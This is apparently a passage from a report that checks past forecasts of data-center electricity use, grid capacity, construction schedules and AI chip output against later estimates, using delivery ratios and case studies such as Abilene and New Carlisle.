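The 2016 report projected nearly flat electricity use, with 73 TWh in 2020. Based on recent experience, it assumed that server shipments would keep growing by 3% a year and that the maximum power of a typical server would stay constant. It also assumed that servers would do more work and waste less power when idle, and that computing would keep moving to "hyperscale" data centers, the very large and efficient sites run by companies such as Google. The researchers calculated that without the efficiency gains made or expected after 2010, data centers would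 have needed over 600 TWh more across the decade. In their most efficient scenario, use fell to about 40 TWh by 2020.

U.S. data-center electricity use began rising in 2017. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at 76 TWh in 2018 and found that use from 2018 to 2020 exceeded every scenario in the 2016 report.

The 2016 forecast implied about 72 TWh for 2018, which gives a delivery ratio of 1.06. It came this close because two errors partly canceled. The forecast put 2014 use at 70 TWh, compared with a later estimate of about 60, and expected 3% growth over the next four years, when use grew by about 27%. The starting point was too high partly because the researchers had assumed the power draw of the largest servers would rise by 7% every year, which produced wattages far above those of any servers manufacturers later shipped.

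In 2024 Shehabi and colleagues blamed the missed growth on the rise of AI, which none of the 2016 scenarios included, but their own figures suggest that AI was only part of the cause. Servers with GPUs went from using less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023, but conventional servers' use also rose, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. Owners were also keeping servers longer. The 2016 report assumed a server lasted 4.4 years, while Berkeley Lab now assumes 5.7 years for conventional servers from 2023. With steady shipments, that change alone would raise the number in service by 30%.

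The 2016 forecast would have been much less accurate if it had been extended to 2023. Three more years at the same slow growth gives about 75 TWh, less than half the 2024 report's estimate of 176 TWh.

### The 2024 forecast and its first check

By 2024, Berkeley Lab's researchers had switched from a single central projection to a range. They projected that US data centers would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, depending on the number of GPUs, the cooling systems, and how heavily AI servers would be used. They combined the high values of every uncertain quantity to get the high figure, and the low values to get the low one. They estimated electricity use by cryptocurrency mining separately.

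The first check came in June 2026, when Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) published the lab's 2025 Update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They estimated that U.S. data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the earlier report's range. They also found that use grew 14% that year, which implies that they lowered the 2023 figure from 176 to about 168 TWh.

They gave two reasons for the lower numbers. Market researchers had reduced their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and industry experts had told the lab that AI servers were less busy than it had assumed. The second change applied to servers used for inference, which means running trained models for users. Operators buy enough of these servers to handle the busiest hours, so many do little at other times. The 2024 report had assumed that they ran at an average of 40% of their computing capacity. The update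 assumed lower levels that reach only 20% by 2030.

An AI server rated at 10 kilowatts might draw 7 when working and 2 when idle. It would average 4 kilowatts at 40% utilization and 3 at 20%, so halving utilization would cut its electricity use by a quarter. Idle power is just as uncertain as utilization. Smith and colleagues used 20% of rated power, based on laboratory measurements, but some experts thought it could reach 50% in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers ready to answer quickly.

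Neither reason for the revision was based on metered electricity use, so the revision is weak evidence that the 2024 forecast was too high. If the old assumption about utilization was correct, electricity use in 2024 was higher than 192 TWh.

The 192 TWh estimate could instead be too high, because it may count too many chips in the United States. According to the market-research firm IDC, about 5.1 million GPUs went into US servers in 2024, mainly H100s and H200s. Epoch AI estimates 2.67 million of those two models worldwide, not counting versions for China. Smith and colleagues also assumed, for lack of better data, that every custom AI chip in IDC's count went to the United States, although Google runs some of its TPUs abroad.

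The update's central projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the 2024 range, even though the chip forecasts behind it changed drastically. IDC cut its forecast of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because the industry was moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips, each of which draws more power. The update also added custom chips, which the 2024 report had left out, and used a 20% higher forecast of total server shipments in 2028. An electricity forecast can evidently stay about the same despite a large error in the number of chips if the power per chip changes in the opposite direction.

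### The International Energy Agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the best-known worldwide figures. In January 2024 it estimated that data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI together used about 460 TWh in 2022, and projected that this could double by 2026, according to the text reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* reported that use would exceed 1,000 TWh in a worst case, but it attributed the whole 460 TWh to data centers.

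The IEA's next major report, in April 2025, estimated that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024 (NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*). The earlier figure of 460 TWh also included cryptocurrency mining, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that use had fallen during an AI boom.

The worst-case forecast for 2026 will almost certainly prove too high. The IEA now estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, and its expected growth rate implies about 555 TWh in 2026. Cryptocurrency mining would have to use another 445 TWh for the total to reach 1,000 TWh, and 365 TWh for it even to double from 460 TWh.

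The regional forecasts from January 2024 also seem to have started from too high a baseline. According to S&P Global, the IEA expected demand in the European Union to grow by 50% to 150 TWh in 2026, which implies 100 TWh in 2022. But the IEA's April 2025 report estimated 70 TWh for Europe in 2024 (REGlobal's *Energy for AI*). Some of the gap may be because the two reports counted different things.

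The same January 2024 IEA outlook forecast that US data-center electricity use would rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026. Berkeley Lab estimates that use was only 176 TWh in 2023, a year after the IEA's starting point, but its newest projection for 2026 is about 300 TWh. If the lab's figures are right, the IEA's forecast for 2026 was too low even though it overestimated use in 2022, because it expected growth of just 7% a year.

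The IEA's October 2024 scenarios for growth in data-center electricity use were much too low. They projected that home air conditioning would add 700 TWh of demand by 2035, more than three times as much as data centers (International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*), which implies that data centers would add less than 235 TWh. By the IEA's later figures, data centers added 70 TWh in 2025 alone. In April 2025, the IEA projected that their electricity use would rise by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, to 945 TWh (IEA's *Energy demand from AI*).

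The IEA's broader message from 2024 still held, even if its forecast underestimated data-center growth by more than half. D'Ambrosio (2024), in *Data centre electricity demand growth*, described data centers as a "relatively small share" of the 6,760 TWh by which he expected world electricity demand to grow by 2030. An increase of 530 TWh would be about 8% of that.

The IEA's April 2025 forecast has been close so far. It projected that data-center electricity use would grow by about 15% a year from 2024 to 2030, which gives 477 TWh for 2025 if growth is even. The IEA estimates that use rose 17% that year, to 485 TWh, and its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes the growth as in line with its projections. This was an easy test, because the forecast was made less than a year ahead and both numbers came from the IEA.

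The world total for data-center electricity use is also a poor test of a forecast about AI. The IEA estimates that electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. Figures in *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) appear to show use in conventional data centers growing by 40% over the same period. Those two growth rates fit the IEA's overall projection only if AI-focused data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of the total. On that basis, they accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in 2025. But an analyst who had expected AI-focused use to grow by 25%, half the actual rate, would have underestimated total use by only 6%.

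Electricity use is an even less reliable measure of computing power. The total computing power of AI chips sold tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates, while electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose by half. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, and many chips sold late in the year used little or no electricity that year.

In its April 2026 report, the IEA raised its central projection for data-center electricity use in 2030 only from 945 to 950 TWh, although technology companies had greatly increased their spending. It argued that shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and high-bandwidth memory would prevent faster growth in the next few years. The similarity of the two figures doesn't show that either projection is accurate.

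### Forecasts in gigawatts

In their 2007 report, Brown and colleagues estimated that the peak load of US data centers was about 7 gigawatts in 2006 and would rise to 12 gigawatts in 2011. Data centers that used 61 TWh in a year would draw about 7 gigawatts if their load were constant.

Berkeley Lab now assumes that data centers use only 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, because they need spare equipment and room for maintenance. Under that assumption, the 61 TWh used in 2006 would have required about 14 gigawatts, and the 2028 range of 325 to 580 TWh would require 74 to 132 gigawatts. Comparing the 7 gigawatts in the 2007 report with the 74 in the 2024 report would therefore exaggerate the expected growth by a factor of two.

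The energy research firm BloombergNEF tracks US data centers individually and has checked its own forecast against the results. Installed capacity passed 47 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 16% more than the firm had expected, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. That implies a forecast of roughly 40.5 gigawatts. Almost every region had more capacity than forecast. Texas had the largest difference, with 8.9 gigawatts against a forecast of 7.4, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the national error. Capacity in the rest of the country was about 15% above forecast.

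BloombergNEF's previous outlook came out in December 2025. If its 16% figure refers to that outlook, the firm was forecasting capacity for the same month, so most of its error must have come from miscounting existing capacity. Such an error would not necessarily grow over time. But BloombergNEF has also raised its base case for 2030 by 52%, and the higher starting point accounts for less than a third of that increase.

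The assumption about how heavily data centers use their capacity matters as much as BloombergNEF's error. Smith and colleagues' growth rate for 2025 implies electricity use of about 234 TWh, an average draw of 27 gigawatts. That would require 53 gigawatts of grid connections at 50% utilization, or BloombergNEF's 47 gigawatts at 57%. Utilization changes over time because operators often request a larger connection than they need at first and then install servers gradually.

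The table lists the forecasts whose target dates have passed. Where a source gave only a growth rate or a percentage error, the forecast amount is calculated from that figure.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Amount forecast | Amount delivered | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity use, Brown and colleagues | Aug 2007 | 2011 | Over 100 TWh | 60–68 TWh, estimated by Berkeley Lab | 0.6–0.7 |
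| US electricity use, Shehabi and colleagues | June 2016 | 2018 | About 72 TWh | 76 TWh, estimated by Berkeley Lab | 1.06 |
| World electricity use, IEA | Apr 2025 | 2025 | About 477 TWh | 485 TWh, estimated by IEA | 1.02 |
| US capacity, BloombergNEF | By Dec 2025 | End of 2025 | About 40.5 GW | Over 47 GW, estimated by BloombergNEF | 1.16 |
| Texas capacity, BloombergNEF | By Dec 2025 | End of 2025 | 7.4 GW | 8.9 GW, estimated by BloombergNEF | 1.2 |

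These errors are much smaller than those for chips and memory, where several forecasts were off by a factor of two. One reason is that much of the electricity goes to ordinary computing, which changes slowly. Another is that three of the five forecasts looked less than a year ahead.

### Have alarming forecasts usually been too high?

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who helped write Berkeley Lab's 2007, 2016 and 2024 reports, thinks people habitually exaggerate how much electricity computing will need. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), he and four co-authors warn regulators about a tendency to overestimate that researchers have documented for decades. He also wrote a 2025 guide on the same subject with two co-authors for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group.

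Koomey and his co-authors point out that data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They argue that forecasters don't know how much computing people will want or how efficiently future machines will provide it. They also warn that developers may request grid connections for the same project in several places, which inflates forecasts based on those requests.

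Several of the forecasts above support Koomey. The 2007 projection was at least 45% too high, and the IEA's worst case for 2026 will miss by a wide margin. Electricity planners have made the same mistake outside computing. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that two decades of 7% annual growth would continue, and the region's public power agency began building five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short of the forecasts, the agency completed only one plant, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

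But data-center electricity use has grown much faster since 2020 than in the flat decade before, so someone who dismissed every forecast of rapid growth in 2020 would have been badly wrong. By Koomey's own figures, data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. Smith and colleagues put it at 4.7% in 2024, even after lowering their estimates. Total US electricity use is roughly 4,000 TWh a year, so data centers went from using about 80 TWh to more than 190 TWh in four years.

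Koomey's historical argument also depends on why the early forecasts failed. Data centers in the 2000s wasted a great deal of electricity. In 2006, cooling and power equipment used half of their electricity, and most servers were nearly idle while drawing much of their maximum power. For years, operators could add computing mainly by reducing this waste.

AI data centers lose less electricity to cooling and electrical equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate that their average PUE was 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all of these losses would save only 13% of the electricity they use. Operators have more room to improve how they use the chips. If inference servers really average 20% utilization or less, operators could in principle serve far more users without buying more servers. This would be difficult, because people tend to want answers at the same times of day.

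More efficient chips and software may not reduce total energy use either. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centers' total use still rose. People use AI more, and agents and video generation can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Shehabi (2025) said in the webinar *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* that GPU efficiency gains were going directly into larger models.

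Shehabi also argued that forecasts three to four years ahead can rest on chip orders and buildings under construction, but longer ones are "anyone's guess". Berkeley Lab's record suggests that even three or four years can be too long when the trend changes. Server growth slowed within about a year of the 2007 report, and electricity use began climbing within a year of the 2016 report. Both times, the researchers had good data on the equipment already in use, but they erred by assuming that recent growth would continue.

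## How much of the announced data-center construction was finished on time?

Forecasts of data-center power often draw on lists of planned sites, most of which haven't been built. The market-research firm GlobalData counted 583 projects announced in 2025, of which 526 had not reached construction, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. Developers who built in 2025 and 2026 often opened their sites a few months late, but together they added a record amount of capacity.

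### From announcement to running site

A developer first secures land and power, which can come from a utility's grid or on-site generators. It also needs building permits, and an air permit if it plans to burn gas. Contractors put up the building, then install and test the electrical and cooling equipment. The tenant installs the chips last. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) estimates that design, permits and construction take two to three years. A project can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

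A data center's reported completion date can vary by half a year, depending on whether it refers to the end of construction or to full operation. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. For an OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, it counts a building as fully operational six months after the completion date in state filings.

Developers can announce a project before they have land, power or permits, so a sum of announcements overstates what they will build. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus and said 300 megawatts of it would start up in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images. They regard a project as past its riskiest stage only when it has at least two of three things: land, a defined source of power and permits.

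Announcements also tend to give the size of the whole campus but the opening date of its first building. CloudBurst, a developer in Texas, planned to open 50 megawatts of a 1.2-gigawatt campus in 2026. Some public estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts for that year, 24 times what the company had planned to open.

### One project, several requests

Utilities' lists of connection requests have the same weakness, and they also count some projects more than once. Koomey told St. John that a developer may approach five or more utilities and build only one data center (*Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That’s a big problem*). An early request commits the developer to little, because it usually signs a binding contract only after the utility has worked out the price and the connection date.

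Suppose a developer wants one 200-megawatt data center and applies to five utilities. The requests add up to 1,000 megawatts. If each utility counts only half of its request, their forecasts still total 500 megawatts, two and a half times what the developer will build. The total would be right if each counted a fifth, but none of them knows about the other four requests.

The totals can become implausibly large. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large customers, mostly data centers, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The grid's record demand is about 85 gigawatts.

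London Economics International argued in a report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, that duplicate requests make utilities' forecasts of electricity demand too high. Utilities increasingly count only part of the demand in early requests, but they have little experience to help them decide how much to count. Many also have a reason not to be too skeptical, because regulators let them earn a return on the power plants and lines they build.

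The consultancy then checked the forecasts against chip supply. Forecasts from regions with about three-quarters of US generating capacity added up to 57 gigawatts of new data-center demand from 2025 to 2030. The consultancy estimated that all the AI chips made worldwide in those six years could use only 63 gigawatts, so the United States would need more than 90% of them. Because the country accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand, the consultancy judged the forecasts not credible.

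This check fails because it is based on chip production growing by only 10.7% a year. Chip companies sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, imply about 0.8 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100e, so the chips sold in 2025 need more than 10 gigawatts before counting cooling. Six years of sales with no growth would add up to roughly the consultancy's 63 gigawatts. If sales measured in gigawatts grew by 30% a year, the six-year total would be nearly 140 gigawatts, and the US forecasts would require about 40% of it. The US total may still be too high, but this comparison with chip supply doesn't show that.

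### Did the requested load appear?

Ohio provides good evidence that many data-center requests for power were speculative. The utility AEP Ohio introduced a rule that new data centers must pay for 12 years for 85% of the power they request, whether or not they use it. Requests to the utility then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*. But AEP Ohio's load forecast includes only customers who have signed agreements, so much of the missing 17 gigawatts may never have been in the forecast.

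The demand Georgia Power expected large customers to add fell by 6 gigawatts between the second and third quarters of 2025. Projects due to start up between the winters of 2028 and 2029 accounted for 1.4 gigawatts of the drop. Staff in the regulatory case said that fewer data-center projects were materializing than expected and that others were late or canceled. Microsoft had complained in 2024 that Georgia Power risked overestimating demand, and had asked regulators to rely mainly on projects with firm commitments.

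Both drops are changes in customers' plans, so they don't show how much of the requested power customers later used. The best figures on that come from California, where the utility PG&E found that its data centers' peak load averaged about 67% of their stated capacity. A utility that planned for 90% of stated capacity, as Bessasparis and colleagues report many do, would overestimate load by about a third even if every site opened on schedule. Some of this gap may close, because a new data center can take several years to fill up.

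### Promised and actual dates

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its methodology, it includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, and it estimates that its sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing power. Because this excludes projects abandoned before construction, the dates below show how late credible projects were, but not what share of announced projects fail.

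Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five American sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total power. By Epoch AI's later estimates, none did so on time. Those estimates are for IT power, which excludes the 20% to 50% that cooling and other overheads add. A site with 626 megawatts of IT power is therefore still below 1 gigawatt of total power, while one with 910 megawatts is above it.

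| Site and milestone | Forecast by | Forecast date | Reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | Crusoe, the developer | First half of 2025 | Sept 2025 | About 3 months |
| Abilene, 1.2 GW | Crusoe, Mar 2025 | Mid-2026 | About 1.15 GW by Nov 2026 | About 4 months |
| Nebius, New Jersey, 50 MW | DataOne, the developer, Mar 2025 | Sept 2025 | Jan or Feb 2026 | 4–5 months |
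| New Carlisle, 1 GW | Epoch AI, Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1–2 months |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | Epoch AI, Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr–June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Fayetteville, 1 GW | Epoch AI, Nov 2025 | Mar 2026 | Not by late Nov 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Abilene, 1 GW | Epoch AI, Nov 2025 | July 2026 | By Nov 2026 | Up to 4 months |

The forecast for the fifth site, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, can't be graded fairly because Epoch AI later stopped counting several of the buildings. It had expected the site to reach 1 gigawatt in May 2026, and after the change it put the site at 676 megawatts of IT power in late November. The Fayetteville forecast was a marginal case, since Epoch AI described the Microsoft site as "borderline 1 GW" from the start.

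Of the five campuses, New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, came closest to its schedule. Epoch AI's table of site power shows its IT power rising from 398 megawatts in June 2025 to 910 in March 2026 and 1,037 by November. These figures are also estimates, which fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

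xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, is the usual example of fast construction. xAI has said that the first phase took 122 days, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 139 megawatts of IT power by early September 2024. But xAI put its machines in an existing warehouse, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a new campus takes. For Colossus 2, xAI projected 12 months from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt. The delay in the table makes that about 14 to 16 months, which is still at the fast end of the range of 1 to 3.6 years that Epoch AI found for sites of this size.

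Abilene has the best-documented history. Crusoe began construction in June 2024, and DatacenterDynamics reported that the first two buildings would have power in the first half of 2025. They missed that date but were running in September, 12 months after the walls started going up. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes this as record time.

Crusoe (2025) promised that six more buildings would bring the Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. By March 2026 the date had moved to the end of the year, according to Converge Digest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site at 824 megawatts of IT power on 1 November, or about 1.15 gigawatts in all. That is slightly ahead of the revised schedule but four months behind the original, an overrun of roughly a sixth on a project that Crusoe had expected to take about two years.

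Outside observers can also mistake finished buildings for running ones. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts because a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only two of the eight buildings were in use.

### OpenAI's capacity against its plans

OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It roughly tripled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, even though its best-known construction project was running late.

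Stargate is a $500 billion plan that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. Abilene was the only one of its seven US sites operating at the end of that year, with about 211 megawatts of IT power and 0.3 gigawatts of total power. This was between 11% and 16% of OpenAI's total, depending on whether OpenAI was counting IT power or total power. Most of the rest came from data centers built by other companies, such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. The three-month delay at Abilene's first two buildings did not affect the year-end figure, because both opened before December.

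Stargate's plans for later years have slipped further. OpenAI announced that its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI now expects the Texas site to be complete in late 2028 and the Ohio site to have less than 0.3 gigawatts. In December 2025 Oracle delayed several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED. These are revised forecasts, so the final delays could be longer or shorter.

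OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. According to PowerStack, the talks failed over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing estimates of the capacity it needed. Within weeks, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next door, with the first building due to have power in mid-2027. A list of canceled projects would include OpenAI's expansion, but the region will end up with about the same capacity if Microsoft's campus goes ahead.

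### Why sites open late

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers delivered equipment late to the Nebius site in New Jersey, and that the electrical and cooling systems then took far longer to install than the building took to put up. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for CoreWeave, blamed its delays in Denton, Texas, on permits, bad weather and design changes needed for Nvidia's GB200 racks. Epoch AI estimates that the Denton site had 67 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025 and 262 by July 2026. Both developers were fairly new to this kind of work, and experienced developers order transformers and switchgear well before construction starts.

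Grid connections can take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so at least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas to generate their own power. These gas plants can also face delays. At Oracle's site for OpenAI in New Mexico, the developers planned two plants that would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The officials postponed their decision on the plants after receiving about 7,155 public comments, and in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less.

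The fuel cells still need a pipeline to supply gas. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

At least 75 data-center projects stalled or collapsed amid local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to a count by the research firm Data Center Watch reported in Fortune (2026). The projects were worth more than $130 billion. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so $130 billion would pay for about 4 gigawatts. If the announced values leave out the chips, the lost or late capacity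 could be three times that.

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. These votes came too late to explain any delay in 2025 and probably matter most for sites where construction has not begun. Earlier local bans had little immediate effect because there was little construction to stop. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that four Indiana counties with construction freezes had no data centers, and that Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned.

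### How totals can grow while projects slip

Sightline Climate, a data firm, checked 110 large projects worldwide that were due to open in 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that the firm found 26% were late and that developers had quietly changed the dates of another 10%. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 gigawatts of capacity still opened that year, a record. Sightline had recorded only nine outright cancellations.

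Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the large projects planned for 2026 to be late. Developers planned at least 16 gigawatts but had only 5 under construction, according to Latitude Media. News sites soon turned this forecast of delays into a claim that nearly half of US data centers planned for the year were "canceled or delayed", as in TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed*.

Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that Sightline's list contained too many speculative projects and missed much of the real construction. They found that two of the largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells its forecast, though, and a forecast that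 hasn't changed may still be wrong. The forecast's stability does show that projects can drop off public lists without affecting a forecast that never included them.

Satellite evidence is disputed in the same way. The analytics firm SynMax found signs of possible delay at about 40% of AI construction sites in April 2026, while OpenAI said its own sites were on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware. SynMax cited slow progress in Milam County, where it could see only one building under construction. But according to regulatory filings, only the first building was due by October, so the project was not necessarily late.

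Suppose developers promise to open 10 gigawatts in a year, and an analyst who expects delays forecasts 6. If 30% of the promised capacity slips, 7 gigawatts open. The delivery ratio is 0.7 against the developers' promises but 1.17 against the analyst's forecast. If another 2 gigawatts delayed from the previous year also open, the total is 9 gigawatts and the ratio against the forecast rises to 1.5.

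This may partly explain why US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast despite widespread delays that year. The share of projects that are late is also a poor measure of how much capacity is late. Sightline found the worst delays among smaller and newer developers, so a quarter of the projects could account for much less than a quarter of the power.

Delays of a few months have a limited effect on total capacity, even if every site is late. If planned capacity doubles every year and every site opens three months late, total capacity on any given date is 16% below plan. An analyst who assumed every site would open on schedule would overestimate capacity by about a fifth. Counting all 1.2 gigawatts of a campus in a year when only 50 megawatts were due is a much larger error.

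## How close were forecasts of the world's total AI computing power?

Forecasting the world's total AI computing power requires estimating how many chips companies have already sold, how fast packaging and memory production will expand, and how powerful the next chips will be. An error in one estimate can cancel an error in another, so the total can be nearly right even when the estimates behind it are wrong. This happened with at least one of three forecasts that people studying AI progress published in 2024 and 2025.

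### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He gave his hardware forecasts in the essay "IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations.

Aschenbrenner assumed that the largest training cluster, the group of chips that trains a single model, would keep growing about 3.2-fold a year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 on the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s, so this trend gives 100,000 in 2024, 1 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. He also assumed that global AI investment would keep roughly doubling every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026.

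He also estimated that the industry would ship 5 to 10 million H100e in 2024. He expected Nvidia to ship about 5 million GPUs, counted each new Blackwell as more than two H100s, and added the chips of Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta. Epoch AI's later quarterly estimates add up to 5.3 million H100e for that year, so the bottom of his range was close and the top was nearly double the total. Nvidia sold about 3.8 million GPUs, a quarter of them weakened H20s, which add little computing power.

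Aschenbrenner's investment figure for 2024 was too low. He estimated that Nvidia receives a bit over 60% of a cluster's cost. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $115.2 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2024, which at that share implies about $190 billion of investment in Nvidia-based clusters alone.

He did better than Wall Street on Nvidia's 2025 revenue. By his account, mainstream analysts expected $120 billion to $130 billion, while he thought it obvious that the company would pass $200 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was between $175 billion and $207 billion.

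### The June 2025 audit

A year after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, an outside auditor checked his numbers against public data and concluded that investment, chip output and electricity use were close to his forecasts, but that the largest cluster was behind. Because 2025 was only half over, several of the figures used as actual results were also forecasts.

The auditor compared a trend value of $300 billion for investment with the total that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend in 2025, about $320 billion, some of which was not for AI. Nvidia's revenue is a better check. At the same 60% share, it implies $290 billion to $345 billion of AI investment through Nvidia alone, so the industry's total was probably above the trend. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a later review with analysis by the AI model Claude, also put infrastructure investment ahead of his forecast.

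The auditor's estimate of chip output relied on a Morgan Stanley projection of 688,000 wafers for AI processors in 2025, which the auditor converted into about 12 million accelerators. Nvidia was expected to get 535,000 of those wafers, or about 9.3 million accelerators at the same rate, but it sold about 4.7 million GPUs. Most were Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the error in units had much less effect on computing power. The whole industry sold about 13 million H100 equivalents that year, within the 10 to 20 million given by doubling Aschenbrenner's 2024 range.

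The auditor also judged that AI's share of TSMC's advanced wafers had met the forecast, despite calculating a share of 6% to 7%, compared with a trend value in the mid-teens. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. That is much closer to the trend, although it is a slightly different measure.

The electricity check was the weakest. The auditor estimated a total of 11 to 14 gigawatts, or 2.3% to 2.9% of average US load, compared with a trend value of 3%. But that total included 7 to 9 gigawatts that companies had contracted or planned for 2025 to 2027 and were not yet consuming. Without them, the total would have been 4 to 5 gigawatts, or about 1%.

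Better data suggest that the forecast was somewhat too low. The IEA's growth rates imply that AI-focused data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. That equals 4% of US electricity generation, the measure Aschenbrenner used for world demand.

### Was the largest cluster behind?

The largest training clusters the auditor could verify in June 2025 had 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, below the trend value of about 300,000. The auditor blamed the shortfall on the difficulty of networking, cooling and powering so many chips in one place.

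Epoch AI's later estimates remove most of this gap. Epoch AI now puts xAI's Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100e in February 2025, and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 300,000 by late June, the month of the audit, and 470,000 in December. Extending Aschenbrenner's trend from August 2022 gives about 270,000 for June and 480,000 for December, so the largest site was close to schedule. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value.

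These estimates are for the largest data center, though, and its operator may not use all of it to train one model. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave a best guess that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The guess is very uncertain because companies rarely disclose such figures. The largest training runs may well have fallen behind Aschenbrenner's schedule, even though companies built sites on time.

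Aschenbrenner underestimated how much power these sites would need. He assumed 1 kilowatt per H100e, below the 1.4 kilowatts he cited for an actual H100, because he expected chips to become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle had about 1.1 gigawatts for roughly 700,000 H100e in 2026, or almost 1.6 kilowatts each. That site uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's newest, so other sites should be closer to his assumption.

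### Epoch AI's range for 2030

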